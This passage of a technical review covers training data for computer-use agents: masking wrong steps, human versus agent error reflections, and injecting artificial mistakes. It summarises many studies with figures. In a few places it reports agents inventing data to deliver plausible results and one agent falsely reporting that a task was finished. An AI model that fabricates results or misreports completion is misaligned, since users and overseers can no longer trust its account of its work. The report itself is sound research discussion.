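Masking did best for both models at every amount of data, and its lead grew with more data. With masking, the larger model went from resolving 6.2% of issues before training to 35.6% after training on 4,096 runs. The paper plots the results of the three methods as curves but does not state the size of the gaps between them.

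*SWE-Lego*, also on coding agents, gives exact figures comparing masking wrong steps with keeping every step. It tested each approach with and without a curriculum, which here means training on shorter runs before longer ones.

| Training | 8B model, issues resolved | 32B model, issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Masking, with curriculum | 42.2% | 52.6% |
| No masking, with curriculum | 40.2% | 50.4% |
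| Masking, no curriculum | 41.8% | 51.8% |
| No masking, no curriculum | 39.4% | 48.8% |

Masking adds 2.0 to 3.0 percentage points, or 10 to 15 issues out of 500. Any one of these gaps could be partly luck, but masking did better in all four comparisons. *SWE-Lego* did not test cutting the errors.

It did test the effect of discarding whole failed runs. Adding about 4,000 runs in which the agent found the right file but failed to fix the bug raised the 8B model's result from 41.0% to 42.2%. A failed recording of the export task may also be worth keeping up to the point where it goes wrong, since someone who ends with "Mrach.pdf" has still shown how to reach the Export window.

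The errors in both papers are mostly ones that software reports, and a valid call usually follows soon after. These results therefore show what masking can do when errors are fairly shallow and fairly reliably marked. Errors in human recordings will be less shallow and less reliably marked.

### Text agents disagree about the harm from unmasked errors

In *AgentRefine*, Fu, He and colleagues (2025) studied errors of judgement as well as invalid commands. GPT-4o wrote a series of text games, playing both the game master and the player. Each game had to include at least two mistakes, such as acting in the wrong place, that the player then corrected. Fu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 8,000 of these games and tested it on five other text-based tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, with a simple average in the last column.

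| Training data | ALFWorld (household chores) | BabyAI (following instructions) | SciWorld (science experiments) | PDDL (planning) | Jericho (text adventures) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors masked, corrections trained | 48.5 | 37.1 | 7.7 | 21.7 | 5.0 | 24.0 |
| No training on corrections | 40.3 | 34.8 | 4.4 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 19.9 |
| New games without errors | 49.3 | 30.4 | 5.5 | 11.7 | 0.0 | 19.4 |
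| Errors and corrections trained | 29.9 | 23.2 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 13.9 |

Training on the errors gave worse results than training on data with no errors. Fu and colleagues report that performance kept falling the longer the model trained on the errors. The four versions rank in the same order when scored on partial progress, so the ranking doesn't depend on a few lucky completions.

In the second row, Fu and colleagues left the corrections in the history but did not train on them, and the model did barely better than one that had seen no errors. An automatic reflector that rejects pressing Escape or clicking Cancel as redundant could therefore remove most of the benefit of keeping the recording.

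Masking also seems to work when some correct turns are marked as wrong. Fu and colleagues had a person check 50 turns that GPT-4 had marked as wrong, and the person judged nine of them to be fine. Masking beat the alternatives even though nearly a fifth of the marked turns may have been good.

A second study of text agents found a much smaller effect. In *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model attempt tasks while a stronger model checked its steps. When the stronger model judged a step wrong, it wrote a reflection and a correction. They added 708 of these runs to half of an existing set of expert runs, then retrained the model from its original state. The scores below are average rewards between 0 and 1 on tests that resemble the training tasks ("seen") and tests that don't ("unseen").

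| Test | Errors masked | Errors trained |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.618 | 0.595 |
| ALFWorld, seen | 0.716 | 0.816 |
| ALFWorld, unseen | 0.719 | 0.719 |
| SciWorld, seen | 0.664 | 0.620 |
| SciWorld, unseen | 0.660 | 0.576 |

The published averages are 0.672 with masking and 0.665 without, a difference too small to rely on. On ALFWorld, the agent completed about 14 fewer of the 140 seen tasks with masking. Chen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that wrong actions do little lasting harm in ALFWorld, so a model that has learned some of them explores more widely. If they are right, masking should matter least in programs where users can undo almost every action.

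Even without masking, the model scored above 0.636, its average after training on the full set of expert runs. This conflicts with *AgentRefine*, where training on unmasked errors gave worse results than training on clean data. The share of errors may explain the difference. Only about one in five of Chen and colleagues' training runs contained a marked error, and they discarded runs with many errors, whereas every game in *AgentRefine* had at least two. Chen and colleagues also used the model's own mistakes, with corrections from a stronger model, which may have made their data more useful than games written entirely by GPT-4o.

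None of these four comparisons used human recordings or a graphical interface.

### Where training on the mistakes did no harm

The strongest evidence against masking is from Ye and colleagues, whose models hardly benefited from it. They used maths problems that a program wrote and solved. At each sentence of a solution, the program sometimes inserted the name of a quantity that the solver couldn't calculate yet, followed by a marker that withdrew it. All versions of the training data were the same length, so those with more errors contained fewer problems. The table shows the average accuracy across all their tests.

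| Chance of an inserted error at each sentence | Trained on everything | Errors masked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8% | – |
| 20% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 97.7% |

On one of the hardest sets, accuracy rose from 78% to 94% when half the sentences came with an inserted error. The models still found the shortest solutions, with almost no unnecessary calculations.

Models trained only on correct solutions did not learn to correct mistakes as well, although their internal states often indicated that they had just made one. Ye and colleagues trained a detector to recognize these states and had the model redo the sentence whenever the detector flagged a mistake. On one hard test set, this raised accuracy from 78% to 80%, whereas training on errors and corrections raised it to as much as 95%. This supports keeping the corrections, whether the builder keeps, cuts or masks the errors.

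Three features of the maths data make its errors less harmful than human errors. The program chose the errors at random, so none was common enough to become the model's first choice, while people make the same wrong choice repeatedly. The withdrawal always came immediately after the error. Naming the wrong quantity also changed nothing in the problem, whereas a wrong click can change a file.

The result also depends on the training method. Ye and colleagues started with a model trained only on correct solutions and first tried LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small addition to it. With the smallest addition and a 20% error rate, accuracy fell from 91.8% to 90.5% with masking and to 85.2% without. With much larger additions, the model roughly matched its original accuracy, and masking raised accuracy by about a point. Accuracy reached 96.9%, with or without masking, only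 when they retrained the whole model on as much text as it had first learned from.

Fu and colleagues point out that their result contradicts Ye and colleagues', but these fine-tuning experiments remove much of the conflict. Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned a finished model on a small amount of new data, as most builders of computer-use agents do. The setups still differ because an ordinary language model has probably read many corrections before fine-tuning, while Ye and colleagues' starting model had read none.

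Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, went further and trained on searches that often failed. Their task was Countdown, a game of combining four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. One small model learned from 500,000 shortest solutions. Another learned from written-out searches for the same problems, with every dead end and backtrack included and nothing masked. About 57% of those searches reached the target, yet the second model solved 51.27% of new problems, compared with 25.73% for the first.

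The search model has an advantage in this comparison because it can try many combinations in one answer, which counts as correct if a solution appears anywhere in it. The model that learned shortest solutions has one attempt. In Countdown, a failed attempt adds only a few more lines of text, but a computer-use agent that explored the same way would open, change and perhaps send things. Gandhi and colleagues' result is therefore more relevant to the reasoning an agent writes before it acts, where it can consider Save As and reject it without clicking anything.

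Later work on the same approach tried to make the searches more efficient. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) starts from a failed search, replaces everything after the point where it went wrong with the next step of the best solution, and lets the model continue from there. The model still reads failed attempts before each correct step, as in a masked recording, but the search no longer depends on finding the answer by chance.

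Du, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic-R1*, also trained a maths model partly on failures followed by successes. Each training example joined two solutions, and in some, a wrong attempt came before another model's correct one. The model scored 82.2% on one competition set, compared with 50.8% when trained on single solutions. It's unclear how much the errors contributed, because other examples joined two correct solutions.

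### Does a mistake in the history cause more mistakes?

Masking a wrong step means the model isn't trained to produce it, but the model still reads it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that reading its own errors can make a model worse. They gave models a list of words with a number for each word, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, of which a chosen share were wrong, and checked whether the model added the next number correctly to whatever total it had reached.

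The more wrong answers the history contained, the more often the model got the hundredth turn wrong. Even models with over 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect at that turn after an error-free history, got worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to models learning to continue a text in the most likely way, since a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

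The effect that Sinha and colleagues measured seems to favor masking mistakes over cutting them. At step 8 of the export recording, the history already contains two mistakes and the person types "Mrach". Keeping that step as a target trains the model to make a third mistake after two others. If people who don't know a program tend to make several mistakes in one task, the whole dataset will teach the model to follow errors with more errors. Cutting the mistakes teaches nothing either way, because the histories then contain no errors. With masking, the mistakes stay in the history but every target that follows them is a correct action, so training works against that effect.

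It is unknown whether masking is enough to offset the tendency of an agent's past errors to lead to more errors. Sinha and colleagues did not train their models on the task, and they say that doing so might change the result. A masked recording also contains a few mistakes that the person repaired, while a struggling agent may have made many without noticing them. None of the masking experiments measured how an agent's error rate changes with the number of errors in its history.

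The effect may also be weaker in agents that reason before each action. Qwen3 models with their "thinking" mode switched on kept their accuracy in the running-total task even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at a task instead of continuing a text, and the models no longer see their reasoning from earlier turns. Prompting an ordinary model to work step by step did not remove the effect. Asking models to recheck their previous total gave mixed results, partly because the checking used up the space for the history.

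The running total is an artificial task, so Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three more realistic benchmarks. They estimated that earlier errors leading to later ones contributed to 48% of the failures on ALFWorld, 33% on WebShop and 20% on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks. These estimates are judgements based on annotators' notes, and an agent may repeat a mistake for other reasons, such as being unable to do the task.

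Shortening the history helped in the running-total task, where the latest total is all the model needs. In computer use, it could remove the only evidence of an error. If the history no longer shows that the agent typed 51, the agent is less likely to work out why the total is wrong. Removing only the mistakes the agent has already repaired might avoid both problems, but the agent would have to identify them correctly.

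### When to cut anyway

The risk of false marks is a further reason to prefer masking for human recordings. If a reflector wrongly marks a good step, masking loses one training target, while cutting also leaves a gap in the history of every later step that refers back to it. Half the marks on human recordings could be false even with a fairly accurate critic, so cutting single steps would damage many good recordings. Neither treatment helps when the reflector misses a wrong step, because the model still trains on it.

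Cutting is better for long repetition. If someone clicks a dead button thirty times before trying the menu, two or three clicks are enough to show that the button doesn't work. The rest push earlier screens out of the history. Because the screen doesn't change between clicks, the builder can delete the extra ones without leaving a visible gap, then mask the few that remain.

Long detours that end where they began may also be worth cutting, since masked steps still use computing time. The builder should first check that nothing else changed. A person who spends twenty steps in a settings panel may return to the same spreadsheet with a different date format, and the screen won't show the change until someone types a date.

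## How well people's mistakes match the agent's, and how many to include

A masked recording can teach an agent to repair only the kinds of mistakes it contains. Its value therefore depends on whether people and agents make similar mistakes, and the available counts suggest that they mostly don't.

### What goes wrong for people and for agents

Hu and colleagues labelled the errors in 100 sampled AgentNet recordings and in 619 failed runs by six agents. They estimate that 84.3% of the AgentNet errors are execution errors, such as misclicks, typing errors and wrong menus. In the agents' failures, execution errors make up only 19.1% of the root causes.

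| Class of root cause | Share of failed agent runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 36.1% | Taking an idle terminal for a busy one and waiting 96 times |
| Termination | 23.5% | Running out of steps, or stopping too early |
| Planning | 21.2% | Opening the 2023 tax return when the task needed the 2024 one |
| Execution | 19.1% | Creating events in the wrong calendar program |

Planning and perception errors together account for 57.3%. All three wrong steps in the "March.pdf" recording would count as execution errors, even the choice of Save As, because that class includes choosing a control with the wrong function. Exporting the wrong sheet would be a planning error.

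People's errors also become visible sooner than the agents' do. Hu and colleagues estimate that errors in AgentNet become visible within one step. In the agents' failures, the median delay is 17 steps. The median AgentNet recording is also 17 steps long, so a typical agent's delay would barely fit into it.

The difference arises mainly because the demonstrator knows the goal. In one of the failed runs, the user wanted his usual order from the restaurant Sweetgreen. Kimi-K3 failed to open the order history at step 3 but carried on, and the error became evident only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished. Someone ordering their own usual lunch would not need the order history. AgentNet's demonstrators chose their own tasks, so they too would have recognised a wrong menu as soon as it opened.

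### How far to trust the comparison

The 84.3% figure is rough. If the 100 recordings contained only 50 errors, for instance, sampling error alone would be about ten percentage points either way. The gap between people and agents would still be wide.

The one-step delay is less certain. Hu and colleagues attribute it to AgentNet's reflector, which compares only neighbouring screenshots and so misses late errors. Bu and colleagues provide better evidence, finding that most of AgentNet's errors show immediately. They asked experienced annotators to find the first step at which each error became identifiable in 300 failed agent runs, then applied the same procedure to AgentNet.

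Human recordings are also largely of tasks that people finished, so most of the errors in them were fixed. The root causes of the 619 failures leave out every misclick that an agent fixed straight away, so 19.1% is probably an underestimate of how often agents slip. This matters less for choosing training data, because an agent needs the least help with errors it already repairs.

The gap between people's mistakes and the agent's also depends on the agent and the length of the task. Bu and colleagues labelled the failures of 12 agents on OSWorld, whose tasks are much shorter than Hu and colleagues' workflows. Inaccurate clicks and drags were the most common type. Together with wrong controls, typing errors and wrong values, they made up about 44% of the labels. So human mistakes match an agent's better when the agent still clicks badly and its tasks are short.

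But the errors that people seldom demonstrate are also among the hardest to recover from. On the takeover test GUI-RobustEval, agents completed 16.7% of tasks after misunderstanding the objective, far fewer than after a typing error.

### Swapping human reflections for agent ones

Bu and colleagues tested whether the mismatch affects training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on different mixtures of 100,000 steps. The human steps came from AgentNet and the agent steps from their own dataset, RoTS. In RoTS, agents attempted tasks, and a stronger model restarted failed attempts with advice. Reflective steps are those whose reasoning corrects an earlier error.

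The first two result columns below come from GUI-RobustEval. The last two come from OSWorld, with a 50-step limit, and show the average success rate over four runs and the share of tasks the model completed in all four. The fourth row comes from a separate experiment with the same model and amount of data.

| Ordinary steps | Reflective steps | Errors noticed | Completed after an error | OSWorld, average | OSWorld, all four runs |
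|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 human | None | 15.6% | 10.4% | 15.3% | 7.8% |
| 90,000 human | 10,000 human | 17.2% | 11.5% | 16.1% | 8.4% |
| 90,000 human | 10,000 agent | 26.6% | 19.5% | 18.8% | 11.6% |
| 100,000 agent | None | – | 12.1% | 18.5% | 8.6% |
| 90,000 agent | 10,000 agent | 32.1% | 22.1% | 21.4% | 14.1% |

The 0.8-point gain on OSWorld from human reflections is about three tasks out of 369. All four measures rose, but each gain is small enough to be due to chance. Replacing these with reflections on agents' errors added another 2.7 points on OSWorld, about ten tasks, and raised the share of inherited errors the model detected from 17.2% to 26.6%.

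About half of the difference between 15.3% and 21.4% is unrelated to mistakes, because agent data without any reflective steps already beat human data by 3.2 points on OSWorld. Adding reflections to the agent data raised the score by another 2.9 points. Reflections mattered far more on the takeover test, where they raised completion after an error from 12.1% to 22.1%. Switching the ordinary steps from human to agent data had raised it by only 1.7 points.

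The ordinary agent steps may have helped because they suited the test. Bu and colleagues collected them on Ubuntu and Windows, and OSWorld runs on Ubuntu, while AgentNet also includes macOS recordings. The tasks themselves overlap, since half of the 20,000 behind RoTS came from AgentNet.

### Is it the errors or the repairs?

Another experiment by Bu and colleagues complicates the conclusion that agents' errors make better teaching material. They built a mixture from plain repeated attempts, without restarting any failures, and again made a tenth of its steps reflective. The resulting model noticed 19.9% of inherited errors, barely more than the model trained with human reflections, and scored 18.1% on OSWorld, no better than the model trained on agent data without reflections. When they added the restarts with advice, the model noticed 28.3% of inherited errors.

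Much of the benefit seems to come from returning to failed runs and working out a repair, so it isn't enough for the errors to come from agents. Human reflections might also do better if they were based on recordings chosen for harder errors, instead of whatever slips AgentNet contained, but nobody appears to have tried this.

Training reflection online may also help, at least on phones. In *GUI-Reflection* (2025), a model that had seen reflective data in its initial training completed 23.61% of the harder tasks after ordinary online training, and 34.72% when the online stage also trained reflection.

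The mixture experiment has other weaknesses. It used one small model, and its four runs repeated only the test, not the training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote AgentNet's reasoning and Qwen3-VL-Plus wrote the reasoning in RoTS, so the reflections differ in more than the errors they discuss. Bu and colleagues, who disclose that they all work for Alibaba Cloud, were also comparing their own dataset with another group's. Their reflective steps include errors by models from the OpenCUA and UI-TARS families, which also supplied failures for GUI-RobustEval. This overlap may have helped on the takeover test, but it can't explain the gains on OSWorld.

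At full scale, the difference in detecting errors is much smaller. OpenCUA-7B, trained on AgentNet, detected 46.3% of the errors on GUI-RobustEval, while RoTS-7B, trained on 800,000 steps of agent data, detected 51.9%. RoTS-7B still scored clearly higher on OSWorld, at 36.3% against 28.2%. The two models differ in more than the source of their recordings, but 100,000 steps may be too few to show how much models can learn from human reflections.

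### Ten per cent, for one model

Bu and colleagues also varied the share of reflective steps in their agent data from zero to 30%, keeping the total at 100,000. The OSWorld success rate was 18.5% with no reflective steps, peaked at 21.4% with 10%, and fell to 14.8% with 30%, which was worse than with none. The share of tasks completed in all four runs also peaked at 10%.

Some of the fall could come from having fewer ordinary steps, since each added reflection replaces one. A more likely cause is that the model learns to expect errors. Suppose it sees an ambiguous screen and, after training with 10% reflective steps, gives a 20% chance that something has gone wrong. Raising the share to 30% multiplies the odds by

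(0.3 / 0.7) ÷ (0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 3.9

if nothing else about the data changes. The 20% then becomes 49%, and the model starts correcting things on a coin toss.

The 10% is a share of steps, not recordings. With its wrong steps masked, the "March.pdf" recording leaves eight actions to learn, and three of them (38%) are corrections. To lower that share to 10%, a builder would have to add 22 ordinary steps, or between four and five clean five-step recordings. Agent data can need the same dilution. After filtering, RoTS held 1.51 million ordinary steps and 700,000 reflective ones, so 32% were reflective. Bu and colleagues used only 80,000 of the reflective steps in their main training set.

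The share of training data devoted to recovery would look very different if counted by recording instead of by step. Hu and colleagues trained a model entirely on recoveries from failed runs, and it improved even on tasks it started from scratch. But their trajectories average 60 steps, and much of a recovery is ordinary work once the agent has found the error.

No one seems to have run the same sweep with human reflections. The best share could well be different, because a model learns less from a typing error and its correction than from a repaired plan, but too many of them may also do less harm. It could also change with the model or the amount of data. Ye and colleagues' maths models benefited from errors in half of their sentences, but a needless correction there added only a few words. I would start at 10% and test a lower and a higher share before settling on one.

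### Correcting what isn't wrong

An agent that has learned to expect errors may undo good work. Bu and colleagues describe one such failure by their trained model on OSWorld, where the task was to show men's large short-sleeve shirts at a discount of at least 50%. The agent mistook a shop page that had not finished loading for the wrong page and clicked Back twice, although it could have continued from where it was.

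The detour did little harm and may not have caused the run to fail. Back on the search results, the agent decided to look for half-price shirts with the price filter, which selects by price, not discount. A needless correction can do more harm in other programs, such as when an agent distrusts a correct spreadsheet and overwrites it.

Bu and colleagues call such behaviour occasional but give no rate. Their awareness score can't measure it, because every case in GUI-RobustEval is supposed to contain an error, so a model that announced a mistake at every takeover would score 100%. The models trained on agent reflections also completed more tasks, so they had learned more than just to report mistakes more often, but some of their higher awareness could still be false alarms.

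A builder can measure false alarms by testing the model on runs in which nothing has gone wrong. These should include half-loaded pages, slow programs and screens that look odd but are correct. If the model flags an error in many of these runs, the training data probably needs fewer reflections, or more examples of someone waiting for a page to load and then carrying on.

### Would longer recordings contain the missing errors?

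The mistakes in AgentNet may differ from the agent's partly because its tasks are short and self-chosen. A professional who spends an hour on somebody else's request can misread a figure, build on it and discover the problem much later. Some of the office errors that Brodbeck and colleagues observed required outside help, which a misclick rarely does.

For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) hired three professionals for each of 16 work tasks. With key presses and scrolls merged, the 48 recordings averaged 981 actions, roughly fifty times as many as in AgentNet. The researchers set the tasks, so the professionals had to work out what someone else wanted, as an agent does. Such recordings are a promising place to look for planning errors, but the study was designed to compare how people and agents organise their work, not to catalogue mistakes and repairs.

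It also suggests that people can demonstrate only some of the agent's mistakes. Agents given the same tasks sometimes made up data to deliver a plausible result. Invented facts were the root cause of 9.1% of the failures that Hu and colleagues labelled. Competent professionals will seldom invent facts, and they can't exceed a step limit because they don't have one.

*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models judge long trajectories, provides the best hint about hidden errors in long human work. Professional annotators made 850 recordings with a median length of about 121 steps, usually across two applications. Reviewers then checked whether each recording fulfilled its own instruction. They accepted 523 and excluded 327, or 38%, because they could not resolve their concerns.

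An unresolved concern may not be an error, because the instruction may have been ambiguous or the screenshots may not have shown enough. The annotators also worked on pairs of nearly identical tasks, which makes it easy to mix up the requirements. Still, if even some of the 327 recordings contain real mistakes, professionals do leave errors unnoticed in long tasks. Those recordings would show how people miss errors but not how they repair them. Lù and colleagues don't label the repairs in the recordings they kept.

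Such data takes a lot of work to produce. The 850 recordings average about 12 minutes each, for a total of 166 hours of video, but the vendor reported four hours of annotation work per recording, or more than seven with reviews. NorthCUA, a family of computer-use agents, relies on agents for its long training examples. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a late stage of training on complete agent workflows whose results passed an automatic check.

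Very long repairs may not be necessary. In an experiment with their agent data, Bu and colleagues limited the number of steps between the error and the end of the task. With no reflective steps, the model completed 12.1% of the takeover cases. This rose to 15.5% with recoveries of up to two steps, 20.7% with up to five, and 22.1% with no limit. The model takes over at most five steps after the root cause in this test, so the results may understate the value of longer repairs. But a builder could probably get much of the benefit from moderately long ones if they repair the right kinds of error.

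Before paying for hundreds of long recordings, a builder could commission a few dozen in which people carry out requests that someone else wrote. Annotators would watch each one to the end and note the class of every error, how long it took to become visible and whether the person repaired it. They would label a sample of the agent's failed runs in the same way. Recording each demonstrator's experience would also help. In *Some surprising differences between novice and expert errors in computerized office work*, Prümper, Zapf and colleagues measured experience by how long someone had worked with computers, how many programs they knew and how much of the day they spent at the machine. If the long recordings still contain mostly misclicks and typing errors, collecting more recordings won't close the gap between people's mistakes and the agent's.

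## Adding artificial mistakes to clean recordings

Recording more human mistakes takes a lot of work, and many will be the wrong kind. Dataset builders can instead add artificial mistakes to clean recordings, a method researchers call error injection. Each recovery example needs a wrong action, the screen that follows it, and a good response. A language model can invent the action and write the response. The screen is harder to get because nobody took the wrong action during the recording.

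### Two ways to get the wrong screen

*GUI-Reflection*, which trains phone agents, solves this in two ways. One keeps the recorded action but changes the goal. A general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the instruction, the surrounding actions, and the screens before and after a chosen step. It then rewrites the instruction so that the earlier actions still fit but the chosen one becomes a mistake that a newcomer to the app might easily make. If there is no natural way to do this, the model skips the step. The screen after the mistake is a real screenshot because the demonstrator took that action.

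A model then writes the next step, in which the agent acknowledges the mistake and either corrects it directly or presses Back. The developers assume that pressing Back returns the phone to the screen it showed before the mistake. This gives them a second example, in which the agent recalls what went wrong and makes the right choice.

The other way to add a mistake is to keep the goal and insert an action that does nothing, such as scrolling down at the bottom of a page or typing before selecting a text field. The screen stays the same, so the developers reuse the screenshot. They also keep the next recorded action and rewrite only the thought before it to mention the failed attempt.

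In both cases the wrong action appears only in the history. The model never trains on it, just as with loss masking.

### Injecting mistakes into the "March.pdf" recording

The table shows three examples that a builder could make from the five-step clean version of the export task. The reasoning is invented.

| Instruction | Last action in the history | Current screen | Reasoning the model learns to write | Action |
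|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a copy of this sheet as a spreadsheet named "March" | Choose Export as PDF | Export window | "This window only makes PDFs, and I need a spreadsheet. I'll cancel." | Click Cancel |
| Same as above | Click Cancel | Spreadsheet | "Export as PDF was the wrong command. I'll go back to the File menu and look for Save As." | Open the File menu |
| Export this sheet as "March.pdf" | Click the file's name in the title bar | Spreadsheet, unchanged | "Clicking the name did nothing. The export command should be under File." | Open the File menu |

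The first two rows use the changed goal. They also show that the assumption about the Back button doesn't fully hold on a desktop. The File menu was open before the mistake, but cancelling the Export window leads to the spreadsheet with the menu closed, so the builder has to reuse the screenshot from the start of the recording. The example has to end when the agent chooses Save As, because the clean recording has no screenshot of the Save As window.

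The third row assumes that clicking the file's name has no effect. In some online editors, clicking the name lets the user rename the file, so a builder should try such actions in the real program.

### What the injected examples achieved

From AndroidControl recordings, the developers made 17,557 examples by changing goals and 15,394 by inserting useless actions. Their ordinary training data had about 265,000 steps. If they used all of these examples, the examples made up 11% of the combined data, close to the 10% share of reflective steps that worked best for Bu and colleagues.

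*GUI-Reflection* compared two models that differed only in whether their offline training included the injected examples. Both then trained on live phone tasks for three rounds, learning only from their own successful attempts. The model with the injected examples completed 23.61% of a set of harder tasks, compared with 14.58% for the model without them.

Some of that large gain may come from training on 33,000 more examples, since there was no control with the same number of extra ordinary steps. The developers also report no results from before the live training. They argue that an agent trained only on clean data rarely attempts a correction, so live training has few corrections to reinforce. If so, injected examples may be most useful as preparation for live training. The final model, which also learned from corrections of its own errors, completed 34.5% of the tasks in AndroidWorld,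 a phone benchmark, compared with 33.0% for UI-TARS-7B.

A separate test suggests that ordinary training on screens can make a model worse at detecting failures. The model is given two consecutive screens and must answer whether the action between them achieved a stated purpose. The base model, InternVL2.5-8B, detected 51.1% of the failures, but only 21.6% after training on locating and describing screen elements. Part of the drop came from answering "yes" more often, since its accuracy on successful actions rose from 74.5% to 94.4%. When the developers added exercises in checking actions, undoing them and trying again, it detected 93.5% of the failures.

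This is better evidence than Bang and colleagues' comparison of different models, because it follows one model through different training. But the harmful training consisted of exercises on screen elements rather than clean recordings of tasks. The failures in the test were also artificial, created by having Gemini write purposes that the recorded actions did not achieve.

### Choosing mistakes the model is likely to make

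A builder can find out where the agent itself is unreliable instead of asking another model to imagine a newcomer's mistakes. In *InfiGUI-R1*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a small base model choose an action several times at each recorded step, with increased randomness. They kept the steps it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. They left out the steps it always got right, because there was nothing to correct, and those it always got wrong, which probably pointed to a more basic problem than poor recovery.

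For each of these steps, they picked one of the model's wrong actions and built two training scenarios around it. In the first, the model is given the screen the wrong action leads to and has to leave it, for example by pressing Back. In the second, the model is back on the original screen, with both the wrong action and the escape in its history, and has to take the action the demonstrator took.

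Suppose the model has the File menu open in the export task and chooses Save As in three of eight attempts. In the first scenario, the model sees the Save As window and is rewarded for clicking Cancel. In the second, it is back at the menu and is rewarded for choosing Export as PDF. Clean recordings contain no examples of choosing Export as PDF with a detour in the history.

The model learned from these scenarios by reinforcement learning, trying various answers and receiving a score for each. A correctly formatted answer with exactly the right action scored 1. The right type of action but the wrong details scored between 0.28 and 0.46, depending on how well the reasoning identified the immediate goal.

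It is unclear how much the scenarios helped. Liu and colleagues added 2,000 recovery trajectories to 10,000 ordinary ones, but did not test an agent trained without the recovery trajectories. InfiGUI-R1 scored 71.1% on the harder AndroidControl test, against 68.9% for UI-TARS-2B, but that test compares the agent's actions with recorded ones, so it can't measure recovery. Liu and colleagues also don't explain how they obtained the wrong screens. A fixed escape action is of limited use outside phone menus, since pressing Back won't restore a spreadsheet cell that the agent has overwritten.

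### Real result pages and drawn ones

*BacktrackAgent* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the wrong screen matters. Its phone agent checks every action after taking it. A generator proposes the action and carries it out. A verifier then applies two fixed rules: the action must be valid, and the page must have changed unless the task is finished. A judger, a trained model, compares the pages before and after the action and decides whether it helped. If either check fails, a third model, the reflector, uses both pages and the actions tried so far to propose a replacement. The cycle repeats until both checks pass or the agent reaches a limit.

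To train the judger and the reflector, the researchers ran the generator on recorded tasks and collected the actions that differed from the recorded ones. The generator therefore produced the mistakes itself, although it did so on fixed recordings. The reflector also trained on a fifth of the correct actions, so that it would learn not to change correct actions that the judger had marked as wrong.

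One of the two datasets, Mobile3M, is a map of 49 apps made by trying every available action on each page, so for most wrong actions it contains the real page that follows. The other, Auto-UI, comes from the recordings in Android in the Wild and has no such pages, so the researchers drew the action on the screenshot taken before it, for example as a red box around the button. They also tried these drawn pages on Mobile3M, which allows a direct comparison with the real ones.

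| Version of the agent | Tasks completed on Mobile3M |
|---|---|
| Generator alone | 48.46% |
| With verifier and reflector | 48.79% |
| With judger and reflector | 53.66% |
| With all three | 54.11% |
| With all three, but no reinforcement learning | 52.18% |
| With all three, but drawn result pages | 49.16% |

The judger adds 5.32 percentage points. The verifier adds only 0.45, because the generator seldom takes invalid actions. The reflector has no separate figure, since finding errors doesn't help unless something replaces them. Nearly all of the gain disappears when drawn pages are used instead of real screens, so the method will probably help much less if the real screen after a mistake isn't available.

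The gain is also smaller than the agent's description might suggest. Out of 1,000 actions on Mobile3M, about 195 were wrong. The agent flagged 85 of those and fixed 24. It also flagged 28 correct actions and made 8 of them wrong. The published correction rate of 38.93% appears to include flagged correct actions that the reflector left unchanged. Among the wrong actions it flagged, the rate is about 28%. Checking every action also roughly halved the agent's speed. In real use, an agent that checks actions only after taking them can't undo some of them, such as sending an email.

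### Injected errors follow their templates

Injecting mistakes takes little human work and produces exact labels, because the builder already knows which step is wrong and needs no demonstrator to correct it. But the injection method also determines which kinds of errors appear in the data. Hu and colleagues labelled 100 trajectories from *GUI-Reflection* and estimated that 71.2% of the errors were execution errors, such as invalid clicks. By this rough measure, the injected errors match those of long-running agents slightly better than AgentNet's human mistakes do, but still poorly. *GUI-Reflection* acknowledges that its data may neglect errors in planning and in breaking down complex tasks.

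Each injected error is also visible immediately, and the next step responds to it. The data therefore has no lasting errors, such as a wrong price that stays in a spreadsheet for ten steps. Bu and colleagues make the same criticism of reflection data built from existing recordings, though they did not train a model on such data to compare it with their own data.

Hu and colleagues report that these trajectories average 3.8 steps, but that figure may be the number of examples made from each recording, since dividing their 32,951 injected examples by their 8,640 trajectories also gives 3.8. The trajectories are short either way, because the AndroidControl recordings themselves average 5.5 steps.

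Matching the agent's errors more closely may not be enough. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three small language models on multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. They injected one to four errors into a fifth of the worked solutions, followed each error with the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step, and masked the error itself. They designed the multiplication errors to resemble real ones, and their generator could exactly reproduce at least 95% of a sample of each model's actual errors.

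The models still learned mainly to correct the injected mistakes. The researchers tested them on solutions cut off just after a mistake. Some of these mistakes were injected, and others were made by a version of the same model trained on clean solutions.

| Model and task | Noticed, injected error | Noticed, model's error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
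| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

In the last case, the model detected most of the real errors but corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of the injected ones. Sometimes it flagged a mistake and then repeated it. Overall accuracy rose by about ten points for two of the models on Sudoku, and little or not at all elsewhere.

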